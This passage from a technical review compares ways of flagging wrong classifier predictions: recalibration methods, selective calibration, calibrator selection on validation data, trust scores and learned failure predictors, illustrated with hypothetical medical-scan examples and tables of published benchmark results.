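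Zhu and colleagues explain that such methods lower the confidence of all predictions, including the easy ones, and so erase information about which examples are hard. The damage was smaller on tasks with more classes, except with focal loss. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues report in their *Supplementary Materials* that the AUROC of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 0.865 to 0.863 with mixup, 0.857 with label smoothing and 0.849 with focal loss.

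These methods also change how many errors the network makes. On CIFAR-100, mixup improved the AURC of three of the four architectures despite slightly lowering their AUROC, because the networks became more accurate. "Useless or harmful" is therefore too strong a description of mixup for a user who cares about the total number of accepted errors.

Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that guide training toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss. One averages the weights from several stages of training, and the other minimizes the loss under the small weight change that would increase it most. On CIFAR-10, the combination cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 4.1% to 0.5% and raised its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938.

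For trained networks, the dispute is mainly about temperature scaling. In *What Can We Learn From the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested it on 523 ImageNet classifiers and concluded that it greatly improves both AUROC and selective prediction. The table compares this finding with those of the two less favourable studies.

| Study | Classifiers | Measure | Effect of temperature scaling |
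|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | AUROC | Slightly worse; negligible gain even when fitted on the test data |
| Galil and colleagues | 523 trained ImageNet classifiers | AUROC and coverage at a required accuracy | Better for most classifiers |
| Rabanser and Papernot | Three architectures on CIFAR-100 | Excess AURC | Almost none, although ECE improved on all three |

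In the CIFAR-100 comparison, Rabanser and Papernot also tested self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples as the network learns. The method slightly reduced both ECE and the gap from a perfect ordering.

The number of classes probably explains part of the conflict. Temperature scaling cannot change how predictions rank by confidence when there are only two classes, and it has far more competing classes to reweight when there are 1,000 than when there are 10.

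Galil and colleagues found that AUROC tended to improve when calibration chose a temperature below 1, which corrects underconfidence, and to get worse when it chose one above 1. Networks with ordinary training on CIFAR are typically overconfident and need a temperature above 1, so the small loss that Zhu and colleagues saw fits this pattern. One possible reason is that the gap between the scores of the top class and the second-highest class is a better guide to errors than the gaps between the top class and all the others. Low temperatures give that first gap more weight.

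Calibration is a poor guide to which network ranks errors best. Across all the classifiers Galil and colleagues tested, lower ECE tended to go with higher AUROC (rank correlation −0.44). But among 28 networks of one family, XCiT, the correlation was +0.76, so the better calibrated networks were generally worse at ranking errors. Temperature scaling raised the ECE of some networks because it minimizes log loss, and lowering log loss can raise ECE.

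Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, tested temperature scaling with two scores that use all the class probabilities. Doctor, an existing method, computes 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is high when the probabilities are spread out. Their own score, REL-U, gives each pair of classes a weight:

REL-U = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

The weights are learned from examples of right and wrong predictions. A pair of classes gets a high weight if both tend to have substantial probability when the classifier is wrong, but not when it is right. If a classifier often confuses cats with dogs but never with ships, then a prediction of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog is more suspicious than one of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for ship. Raw confidence and Doctor give both predictions the same score. The table shows errors accepted before and after temperature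 scaling, again with 95% of right predictions accepted.

| Network and dataset | ECE | Doctor | REL-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 31.1% → 28.2% | 32.7% → 27.7% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 44.4% → 45.9% | 45.7% → 46.6% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 24.3% → 23.0% | 26.2% → 24.2% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 40.0% → 38.7% | 40.6% → 38.9% |
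| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.41 → 0.03 | 76.0% → 55.4% | 51.7% → 53.0% |

On CIFAR, the networks were already well calibrated, and the changes were small and mixed. On ImageNet, calibration helped Doctor a great deal and made little difference to REL-U, which still accepted fewer errors than Doctor. Doctor's large gain also fits the pattern in temperatures. A ResNet-50 usually classifies at least three quarters of ImageNet correctly, and an overconfident network with that accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.25. The reported ECE of 0.41 therefore suggests that the network was underconfident and that calibration chose a temperature below 1.

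The temperature that gives the best probabilities may not be the best one for finding errors. When Dadalto and colleagues tuned REL-U for detection instead, errors accepted by the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 27.7% at the calibrated temperature to 18.3%. However, they tuned more than the temperature. They also adjusted the learning of the weights and slightly altered each image before scoring it.

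### What recalibration does change

Recalibration changes how many predictions pass a fixed threshold, even when their order stays the same. Galil and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that is right 40% of the time and gives every right prediction a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.4. It ranks every right prediction above every wrong one, but a system with a threshold of 0.90 would reject them all. If a calibrator moved 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, the same threshold would accept every right prediction and reject every wrong one.

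Overconfidence is the more likely problem for the hospital. This example uses 1,000 invented scans in four groups and a calibrator that replaces the model's raw confidence for each group with its accuracy on that group.

| Raw confidence | Scans | Errors | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 300 | 45 | 0.85 |
| 0.92 | 120 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 32 | 0.60 |

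If an error is as bad as 20 second readings, Chow's rule is to abstain when confidence is below 0.95. With raw confidence, the system answers 800 scans and gets 55 wrong, and radiologists reread the other 200. The total burden is equivalent to 55 × 20 + 200 = 1,300 second readings. With recalibrated confidence, the system answers only the 500 scans in the top group and gets 10 wrong, and radiologists reread the other 500, so the total is 10 × 20 + 500 = 700. Recalibration nearly halves the burden because the rule depends on correct probabilities. The hospital could have got the same result by raising its raw threshold to 0.98, but it would have needed labelled data to know that.

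If radiologists have time to reread exactly 200 scans, they reread the bottom two groups with or without recalibration and find the same 62 of the 117 errors.

Recalibration can also make high-confidence errors seem to disappear. At a threshold of 0.90, the table has 85 such errors by raw confidence and only 10 by recalibrated confidence. The classifier still makes the same mistakes, but 75 of them have moved below the threshold, along with 345 correct predictions. Someone would have to reread all 420 to catch those 75 errors. A fair comparison of detectors therefore has to define high-confidence errors by raw confidence throughout and keep the review budget fixed.

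### Calibrating only the accepted predictions

An ordinary calibrator is fitted to all predictions together, so it can hide a group of inputs on which the probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a model makes 1,000 "no cancer" predictions at 0.97 confidence, of which 900 come from a familiar scanner and are right 97% of the time, while 100 come from a new scanner and are right 67% of the time. Overall accuracy is 94%, so a calibrator that uses only the confidence changes every 0.97 to 0.94. This is slightly too low for the familiar scanner and still far too high for the new one.

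Fisch and colleagues propose rejecting inputs like those from the new scanner. They aim for selective calibration, which requires probabilities to match observed frequencies among the accepted cases:

P(positive | p = t, accepted) = t, for every t

One approach is to train a separate selector network that rejects cases so that the calibration error among the rest is small. The original classifier stays unchanged. Simulated changes to the inputs during training prepare the selector for unfamiliar data. In the scanner example, an ideal selector would reject the 100 scans from the new machine. The remaining predictions would be calibrated at 0.97, and radiologists who reread the rejected scans would find 33 of the 60 errors.

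In *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024) train the selector and a calibrator together. The user chooses what share of cases to reject, and the selector learns to remove those that prevent a simple calibrator from fitting the rest. For example, if predictions on the familiar scanner's scans were right only 92% of the time, the selector could reject the new scanner's scans and the calibrator could lower confidence on the others from 0.97 to 0.92. Their method gave lower calibration error than a range of alternatives on medical images and on classification tasks for which the model had seen no labelled examples.

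Both methods can find confident errors that no function of confidence could separate from correct predictions, because their selectors use features of the input. But the selectors are designed to detect unreliable probabilities, including ones that are too low. If the classifier gives a group of scans a confidence of 0.70 but gets 99% of them right, the group is badly calibrated, and a selector that rejected it would send radiologists mostly correct predictions.

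## What does choosing a calibrator on validation data achieve?

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression can turn one classifier's outputs into different sets of probabilities, and nobody knows in advance which set will be best. Engineers usually fit several calibrators and choose between them using held-out data, as Cenacchi and colleagues did for the recalibrated baselines in *FALCON-Discover*. The choice depends on the data and the score they use, and the chosen calibrator may not be the one that finds the most high-confidence errors.

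### How the selection works

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled scans. Its engineers train the classifier on 6,000, keep 2,000 for validation and hold back the last 2,000 for the test. They shouldn't fit calibrators on the training scans. Ferrer and Ramos explain that most modern classifiers are well calibrated on the examples they learned from, even if they are badly calibrated on new ones, so a calibrator fitted on those examples would change their confidence very little.

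The engineers divide the validation scans into five parts, keeping all of a patient's scans in the same part. They fit each candidate calibrator on four parts and score it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. One candidate should leave the probabilities unchanged. The engineers pick the candidate with the best average score, refit it on all 2,000 validation scans and freeze it. They use the test set only once, after this step.

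If they fitted and scored the candidates on the same scans, isotonic regression would score at least as well as nearly every other candidate. Ferrer and Ramos point out that, on the data used to fit it, isotonic regression reaches the best Brier score and log loss possible for any never-decreasing map. Temperature scaling, beta calibration, Platt scaling with a positive slope and no recalibration are also never-decreasing maps, so none of them could score better on either measure.

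This advantage can vanish on new scans. If the 30 validation scans with the lowest probability of cancer all happen to be healthy, isotonic regression gives every scan in that range a probability of exactly 0. If a later scan in that range has a tumour, its log loss is infinite unless the software caps the loss.

Even when calibrators are fitted and scored on separate data, the chosen calibrator's validation score is too optimistic, because picking the best of many scores favours those that were high partly by luck. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes an agent that answers business questions by writing database queries. Lee added a confidence threshold below which the agent would abstain or pass the question to a larger model. He chose the threshold on 80 validation tasks that he had already used several times. With the threshold, the agent handled 59 of those tasks correctly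 instead of 58. On 80 test tasks, it handled 43 correctly with the threshold and 45 without. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the validation result was not a good reason to prefer the threshold.

### Calibration and refinement

Which calibrator wins also depends on how the engineers score the candidates. If they use ECE, they could end up with the constant prediction that Ferrer and Ramos warn about, which gives every case the base rate (the overall share of positive cases). *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) included such a predictor among 21 classifiers. It had the best average rank on a calibration index related to ECE but finished near the bottom on log loss.

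Proper scores avoid this problem. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probabilities, and both the Brier score and log loss have this property. Any proper score splits into two parts. For the Brier score with two classes, let r be the share of positive cases among all those that received the same output p:

Brier score = average of (p − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

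The first average is the calibration error, which is zero if every output matches the observed frequency. The second is the refinement error, which is low if the outputs separate the cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative.

Suppose a model gives half the scans a 0.9 probability of cancer and the other half 0.1, but 70% of the first group and 10% of the second actually show cancer. The table compares the model's outputs with two recalibrated versions.

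| Output | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (raw) | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 for every scan | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Both recalibrated versions are perfectly calibrated, but the constant has a worse Brier score than the raw model because it no longer separates the two groups.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibrators, uses this split to argue for comparing calibrators by the change in a proper score. A calibrator uses only the model's outputs, so it cannot lower the refinement error. That error stays the same if the calibrator keeps different outputs different, and may rise if it merges them. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from better calibration, and any information the calibrator destroys makes the score worse. Engineers also don't need to estimate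 the calibration error itself, which is difficult and depends on the choice of bins.

The same calibrator can rank best on one score and worst on another. On 832 two-class experiments in the benchmark, histogram binning with equally filled bins reduced ECE more than any other calibrator, by 0.024 on average. It also had the worst Brier score, 0.0044 higher than with no recalibration, and it lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points.

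Researchers agree less about which proper score to use. Berta and colleagues, unlike Ferrer and Ramos, prefer the Brier score because a single prediction can make log loss infinite. On the same 832 experiments, isotonic regression improved the Brier score by 0.002 but worsened log loss by 0.16. An engineer worried about confident mistakes would want to know about the worse log loss.

### Which calibrators won, and by how much

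Berta and colleagues collected stored predictions from 1,791 model-dataset pairs, and tested 19 calibrators on two-class tasks and 19 on tasks with more classes. Their main measure was the win rate, the average share of other calibrators that a calibrator beat on Brier score. On two-class tasks, the calibrators with the highest average win rates were quadratic scaling (Platt scaling with an added squared term), Platt scaling of the log-odds and beta calibration. On tasks with more classes, structured matrix scaling ranked first. It mixes the log probabilities of all classes, as Dirichlet calibration does, but penalizes large parameters according to the number of classes and examples.

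Four of the benchmark's authors had proposed quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, but they have published the code and predictions so that others can check the comparison. The margins were also often tiny. The table shows the average reduction in Brier score on two-class tasks, multiplied by 1,000, so higher is better and negative numbers mean recalibration made the score worse.

| Calibrator | Older tabular models | Recent tabular models | Image models |
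|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 3.6 | 2.5 | 32.1 |
| Beta calibration | 3.4 | 2.5 | 31.7 |
| Platt scaling of the log-odds | 3.0 | 2.5 | 33.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.4 | 1.4 | 28.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.3 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Histogram binning, equally filled bins | −4.4 | −3.0 | 26.0 |

The type of model mattered far more than the choice among the better calibrators. For both groups of tabular models, the 95% confidence interval around even the best average includes zero. Every method in the table helped the image models, but this column covers only 13 experiments on three datasets. Eight of those experiments used breast or pneumonia images, the closest to the hospital's task.

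Before recalibration, those image models made some errors with near certainty. Platt scaling cut their average log loss by 1.02, so it must have been at least 1.02 to begin with. A model that gave every case a probability of 0.5 would have had a log loss of only 0.69. Recalibration removed much of the loss from these errors by making extreme probabilities less extreme.

Recalibration also made predictions worse in some groups of experiments. In 84 experiments with recent tabular models and more than two classes, 14 of the 19 calibrators worsened the average Brier score, and the best improved it by only 0.0003. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, calibrating each class separately made the model worse with every method tried except Platt scaling. The rankings may not hold for raw confidence, because Berta and colleagues judged the probabilities of all classes together. They warn that other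 methods might do better if only the largest probability has to be right.

To measure how often recalibration helps, Manokhin and Grønhaug trained their 21 classifiers on 30 two-class tabular datasets, with five train-test splits of each, and applied five calibrators. One was the Venn–Abers method, which runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case labelled negative and once positive, and merges the two results. Venn–Abers lowered log loss by 14.2% on average, compared with 13.7% for beta calibration and 9.8% for Platt scaling, while isotonic regression raised it slightly.

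Despite these averages, calibration often failed to help in individual runs. Beta calibration helped most often, but it improved log loss in only 67.1% of runs and the Brier score in 57.5%. Platt scaling improved log loss in 49.8%. Strong classifiers such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICL, a neural network pretrained for tables, seldom gained anything. All five calibrators lowered the AUROC for classes more often than they raised it.

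Part of the harm may come from smaller training sets rather than from the calibrators. Manokhin and Grønhaug held back some of each recalibrated model's training data to fit the calibrator, so the raw model they compared it with had learned from more examples. They also ran no significance tests. But gains on strong tabular models were also small in the other benchmark, where raw and recalibrated probabilities came from the same trained model. The large average gains for Venn–Abers probably come largely from weak classifiers with default settings, whose probabilities had more error to correct.

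### Small validation sets

A calibrator can also make good probabilities worse by fitting chance patterns in the validation data. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) looked for this in nine credit-risk datasets. On each, Cavus trained up to 20 models, kept those whose AUROC for predicting the class was within 5% of the best, and applied Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration. He measured ECE and how often the other models disagreed with the best one about an applicant.

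On five datasets, recalibration lowered both numbers. On two others, with 1,000 and 1,319 applicants, it raised both. Cavus describes the models for these two as already well calibrated. He suspects that the more flexible calibrators fit noise because the validation sets had only 200 to 264 applicants, but the study cannot confirm this. A third dataset was about as small, with 1,225 applicants, but Cavus does not list it among those where recalibration backfired.

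The measurements are noisy too. With 200 test cases in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of around 0.05 by chance. Results from 20 models are also not independent if the models share the same few validation and test cases. In practice, engineers with a few hundred validation cases should prefer calibrators with few parameters and include "no recalibration" among the options they compare.

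### Choosing for confident errors

A calibrator can win on a proper score and still be the wrong choice for finding high-confidence errors. The score averages over every prediction, and a large improvement among doubtful cases can outweigh a smaller one among confident cases. Suppose the validation data contain these 10,000 predictions:

| Prediction | Raw confidence | Number | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
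| Either class | 0.75 | 4,000 | 65% |
| "No cancer" | 0.94 | 5,000 | 99% |
| "Cancer" | 0.96 | 1,000 | 90% |

Calibrator A corrects confidence only on the doubtful predictions, from 0.75 to 0.65, which lowers the Brier score by 0.4 × 0.10² = 0.004. Calibrator B corrects it only on the confident ones, to 0.99 and 0.90, which lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.06² = 0.0016, so engineers who choose by Brier score pick A.

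There are 150 high-confidence errors, 50 among the "no cancer" predictions and 100 among the "cancer" predictions. Suppose radiologists can check 1,000 of the confident predictions, starting with the least confident. With calibrator A, they check only "no cancer" predictions and find about 10 errors. With calibrator B, they check all the "cancer" predictions first and find 100.

Log loss puts more emphasis than the Brier score on thresholds near 0 and 1. Ferrer and Ramos show that a proper score is a weighted average of the costs of decisions made at every possible threshold. The Brier score's weight relative to log loss is about a fifth as large at a threshold of 0.95 as it is at 0.5. Switching to log loss does not solve the problem, because it also measures how good the probabilities are rather than which predictions a reviewer would open first.

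A calibrator with a good Brier score may change the order very little. When Berta and colleagues used a small tree-based model as a calibrator, forcing it to preserve the original order of p improved its Brier score. If every candidate is a strictly increasing map of raw confidence, they all give the same order, so the choice between them makes no difference to the reviewers.

Engineers could instead choose the calibrator with the highest capture on the validation data, but high-confidence errors are rare. If they occurred at the same rate as in Ahmed and Abbas's plant classifier, a validation set of 2,000 images would contain about 10 errors with confidence above 0.95, so each error would change capture by about 10 percentage points.

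Suppose one calibrator would catch 60% of high-confidence errors in the long run and another would catch 50%. With 10 errors, and if the two calibrators' successes were independent, the worse one would catch more about 25% of the time and tie about 16% of the time. Both face the same errors, so the real odds depend on how often they catch the same ones. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many errors, which requires about 8,000 labelled images. The Brier score is much less noisy because every prediction contributes to it, but it doesn't measure how many high-confidence errors a calibrator catches.

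More validation data won't help if the data leave out the kind of error that matters. Lee's database agent is an example, although the model that failed there was a failure predictor, not a calibrator. The agent originally scored its confidence with a hand-made rule based on its own checks. It returned only answers that had passed those checks, so most answers got the same score during development, and isotonic regression reduced all the scores to a constant.

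Lee replaced the rule with a logistic regression that predicted whether an answer was right from features such as the length of the query and the number of tables it joined. He fitted it only on questions that the database could answer. Long, complicated queries were more likely to be wrong, so the model gave short ones a higher probability of being right. But the test also included questions that the agent should have declined or asked the user to clarify, and an agent can write a short query with high confidence even when the question has no answer.

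The agent returned 37 answers in the test. All 24 answers to answerable questions were right, and the other 13 were wrong because the agent should not have answered. The fitted model had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.436, compared with 0.164 for the hand-made rule (lower is better). Ranking the answers at random would give about 0.35 on average, the overall error rate, so the fitted model did worse than chance. It also had a worse ECE than the hand-made rule, 0.337 against 0.189, and a worse Brier score, 0.336 against 0.253.

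The explanation is plausible, but 37 answers is a very small sample. A single wrong answer ranked first adds about 0.11 to the area, while the same answer ranked last adds less than 0.001, so the positions of a few answers could account for much of the gap. The 13 errors are also not fully independent, because Lee generated the questions from a small number of templates. He also discloses that wording from the test questions got into the agent's rules during development. He removed it before the test, but his earlier design decisions may still have benefited from it.

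## How does a trust score work, and when does it beat confidence?

If a classifier gives two scans the same probabilities, a calibrator that uses only those probabilities can't give the scans different scores. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed the trust score in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It can score the two scans differently because it also uses the training examples.

### From distances to a score

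The method treats each example as a point in a space where similar examples lie close together. For tabular data, the coordinates can be the values in the table's columns. For images, engineers usually use the outputs of a late layer of the neural network, called features.

The engineers first remove isolated training points, which may be outliers. For each point x they compute

rₖ(x) = the smallest radius around x that contains k training points of x's class, counting x itself

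A large radius means x has few close neighbours. The engineers drop the fraction α of points in each class that have the largest radii. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation on the training data. They tried values such as 1/4 and 1/8 and kept the one that worked best for finding wrong predictions.

For a new input, the engineers measure the distance to the nearest remaining point of each class and take a ratio:

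trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the classifier outputs "no cancer" with raw confidence 0.97. If the nearest healthy scan is at distance 2 and the nearest tumour scan is at distance 1, the trust score is 1/2 = 0.5. The scan is closer to a known tumour scan than to any healthy one, so a radiologist should check it despite the high confidence. Another scan with the same confidence, at distance 0.5 from the nearest healthy scan and 2 from the nearest tumour scan, would have a trust score of 2/0.5 = 4.

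A trust score depends only on the ratio of two distances. A scan that is 20 units from the predicted class and 40 from the nearest other class gets a score of 2, the same as a scan at distances 0.2 and 0.4, so an input unlike anything in the training set can still get a high score.

A score below 1 means that the nearest remaining training point is not in the predicted class, so the classifier disagrees with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of its closest training example. When there are only two classes and the two classifiers disagree, exactly one of the classifiers is right. The table shows the consequences for two invented models on the same 1,000 scans.

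| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 100 | 40 |
| Errors by nearest neighbour | 60 | 60 |
| Scans that both get wrong | 40 | 30 |
| Trust scores below 1 | 80 | 40 |
| Model errors among these | 60 (75%) | 10 (25%) |

With two classes, most warnings are correct only if nearest neighbour makes fewer errors than the model. The stronger model's warnings are still worth checking, because 25% of the flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 4% of all its predictions. But 30 of its 40 errors score above 1 and get no warning, because nearest neighbour makes the same mistake.

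### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a high or low trust score is informative. They assume that each class lies mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the data, that α exceeds the share of noise, and that each class has a dense region with a regular boundary. A further assumption links distance to probability. If d(x, Mᵢ) is the distance from input x to the dense region of class i, and γ is a margin, then

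if d(x, Mᵢ) / d(x, Mⱼ) < 1 − γ, class i is more probable than class j at x

The theorem compares the classifier with the best possible one, which always picks the most probable class. With enough training data, and with high probability:

- if the trust score is far enough below 1 − γ, the classifier disagrees with the best possible one
- if the trust score is far enough above 1 / (1 − γ), the classifier agrees with it

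For γ = 0.2, these limits are 0.8 and 1.25. The theorem doesn't cover scores between them, and this range is wider when there are fewer training examples.

Much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption about distance. If an input is clearly closer to another class than to the predicted one, the assumption makes that other class more probable, so the prediction can't be the best one. The harder part of the proof shows that distances to a finite training sample approach the true distances. How quickly they do so depends on d, the number of dimensions of the surface, rather than on the number of coordinates. Halving the error bound takes at least 4ᵈ times as many examples, which is 16 times for d = 2 and about a million times for d = 10.

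Jiang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that trust scores will identify errors. Suppose 70% of patients whose scans look a certain way are healthy and 30% have cancer. The best possible classifier predicts "no cancer" for all of them. A model that does the same can get a high trust score for every patient and still be wrong about 30% of them. If it predicted "cancer" instead, its trust scores could all be low, though 30% of its predictions would be right.

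Reviewers also need to know whether a prediction with a trust score of 1.5 is more likely to be wrong than one with a score of 3, and the theorem does not show this either. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) argues that the true class will probably rank higher among the model's outputs as the trust score rises. This is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues did not prove it.

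### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five small tabular datasets, each with a neural network, a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) and logistic regression. In each run, they used half the data as reference points for the trust score and the other half for testing. They sorted the test predictions by score and measured the share of errors among the lowest-scoring ones. The trust score consistently did better than the model's own confidence. It also did better than the ratio of distances to the two nearest classes, which doesn't use the model's prediction and so can only show that an input lies near a boundary.

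The trust score's lead over confidence shrank as a neural network trained for longer on handwritten digits and became more accurate. This is expected from the comparison with nearest neighbour, since a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for nearest neighbour to correct.

On larger image datasets, the trust score gave little or no improvement. The networks were 99.07% accurate on MNIST digits, 95.45% on house numbers and 93.56% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 70.48%, Jiang and colleagues call the outcome "essentially a negative result". Even when a classifier has low accuracy, therefore, a trust score is useful only if the distances contain information that the classifier has missed.

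*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* did not compare the trust score with recalibrated confidence, because calibrators typically leave the confidence ranking unchanged, at least with two classes. That is a good reason to leave out temperature scaling on two-class tasks, but some of the paper's datasets had ten or more classes, and there temperature scaling can change the ranking.

### Learning to predict failures

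Unlike a trust score, which follows a fixed formula, a failure predictor learns from examples which predictions are likely to be wrong. The simplest failure predictor is a classifier that labels each prediction "right" or "wrong". *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes one for chest X-rays, a logistic regression that combines signals such as the X-ray classifier's margin and how much that classifier's output varies when the image is slightly altered. The predictor's training set had 3,080 patients, and its evaluation set had another 3,081 from the same source.

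Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, used the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class as the predictor's target. With two classes, the target is 0.03 for a wrong prediction at 0.97 confidence, 0.45 for a wrong prediction at 0.55, and 0.97 for a right prediction at 0.97. Confident errors therefore get the lowest targets, whereas a right-or-wrong target would be the same for both errors.

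If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, and if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the prediction must be wrong. But computing this probability for a new scan requires knowing the correct class. ConfidNet estimates it from the classifier's features, and the estimate doesn't carry the same guarantee. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) also states that the rule holds only for correctly labelled examples.

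The 2019 experiments compared ConfidNet with raw confidence and trust scores. The table gives average precision for errors, the same measure that was 48% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier. CamVid is a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel.

| Dataset and network | Raw confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
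| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.1% | 35.9% | 45.9% |
| House numbers, small convolutional | 48.2% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.4% | 38.1% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.0% | 66.8% | 73.7% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.5% | 20.4% | 50.5% |

The trust score was much better than raw confidence only with the simplest network. With the other MNIST network it led narrowly on one measure, but its AUROC was slightly lower than that of raw confidence (0.982 against 0.986). The CamVid comparison is unfair to the trust score because every training pixel is a possible neighbour, and Corbière and colleagues had to discard most of them to make the search feasible.

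ConfidNet came first on every row, but this depended on training it on the classifier's own training images. Training it on a held-out tenth of the data instead lowered its average precision with the simplest network from 57.3% to 33.4%, below the 37.7% for raw confidence. It also fell below raw confidence with the other MNIST network and on house numbers. A tenth of MNIST's training set is 6,000 images, and a network that is more than 97% accurate makes fewer than 180 errors on them, so ConfidNet has very few errors to learn from.

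Later tests did not confirm the lead over raw confidence either. Jaeger and colleagues found that a simple softmax baseline performed best overall.

### Combining neighbours with confidence

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, argue that neighbours and classifier outputs are both useful, and that a fixed ratio wastes much of the information in the neighbours. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the K nearest training examples in every class and turns each distance into a similarity:

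similarity = exp(−distance)

A small network takes these similarities and the classifier's probabilities and outputs a new probability for each class. The score is the new probability of the class the classifier originally predicted. Xiong and colleagues train this network on validation data and suggest K = 5 for tables and K = 10 for images.

The trust score was tested on three tabular datasets. The task in Letters is to identify which of the 26 letters of the alphabet an example shows. In Landsat it is to identify the type of land from satellite data, and in Card default it is to predict which credit-card customers will fail to pay. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

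| Dataset and classifier | Raw confidence | Temperature scaling | Trust score | ConfidNet | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.958 | 0.908 | 0.991 |
| Letters, random forest | 0.939 | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.858 | 0.965 |
| Letters, neural network | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.885 | 0.799 | 0.950 |
| Landsat, logistic regression | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.916 | 0.895 | 0.934 |
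| Landsat, random forest | 0.903 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.912 |
| Landsat, neural network | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.881 | 0.860 | 0.918 |
| Card default, logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.676 |
| Card default, random forest | 0.689 | 0.687 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| Card default, neural network | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.697 |

The trust score beat raw confidence in three of the nine cases, two of them with logistic regression. Logistic regression draws straight boundaries between classes, so it misses curved ones that nearest neighbours can follow. With the random forest, the trust score always did worse than raw confidence.

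Temperature scaling should have been in the original comparison. With the neural network on Letters, it raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.938, while the trust score reached 0.885. On Card default, which has two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how confidence ranks the predictions, yet its AUROC differs from that of raw confidence by up to 0.005, so gaps that small in the table mean little.

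NeighborAgg had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine cases. But its network is effectively a second classifier trained on extra labelled data, and its AUROC of 0.991 on Letters suggests that it can often identify the right letter when logistic regression does not. In that case, it may be better to replace the first classifier than to use the second one to check it.

Adding distance to confidence can also reduce performance. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained one network on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from each image's features to the centre of its predicted class. A logistic regression on raw confidence and entropy, fitted on 1,000 images, gave an AUROC of 0.924. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC to 0.881.

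This may be partly because raw confidence and entropy barely vary among very confident predictions, so the distance largely determines their order. The regression learned its weights from 1,000 images, only 76 of which were misclassified. It was also fitted to produce good probabilities rather than a good ranking.

Three of these studies tested a distance-based score on CIFAR-10, with different results.

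| Study | Distance-based score | Its AUROC | Raw confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbière and colleagues | Trust score | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Trust score | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance | 0.557 | 0.837 |
| Gogulapati | Distance to the centre of the predicted class | 0.822 | 0.923 |

The two trust scores performed about equally well, but one beat raw confidence and one fell below it because the networks' confidence differed so much in quality. The other two scores did worse, and neither compares the predicted class with the nearest other class. Gogulapati says his distance is simpler than a trust score, and his result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence against trust scores.

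### What the distances depend on

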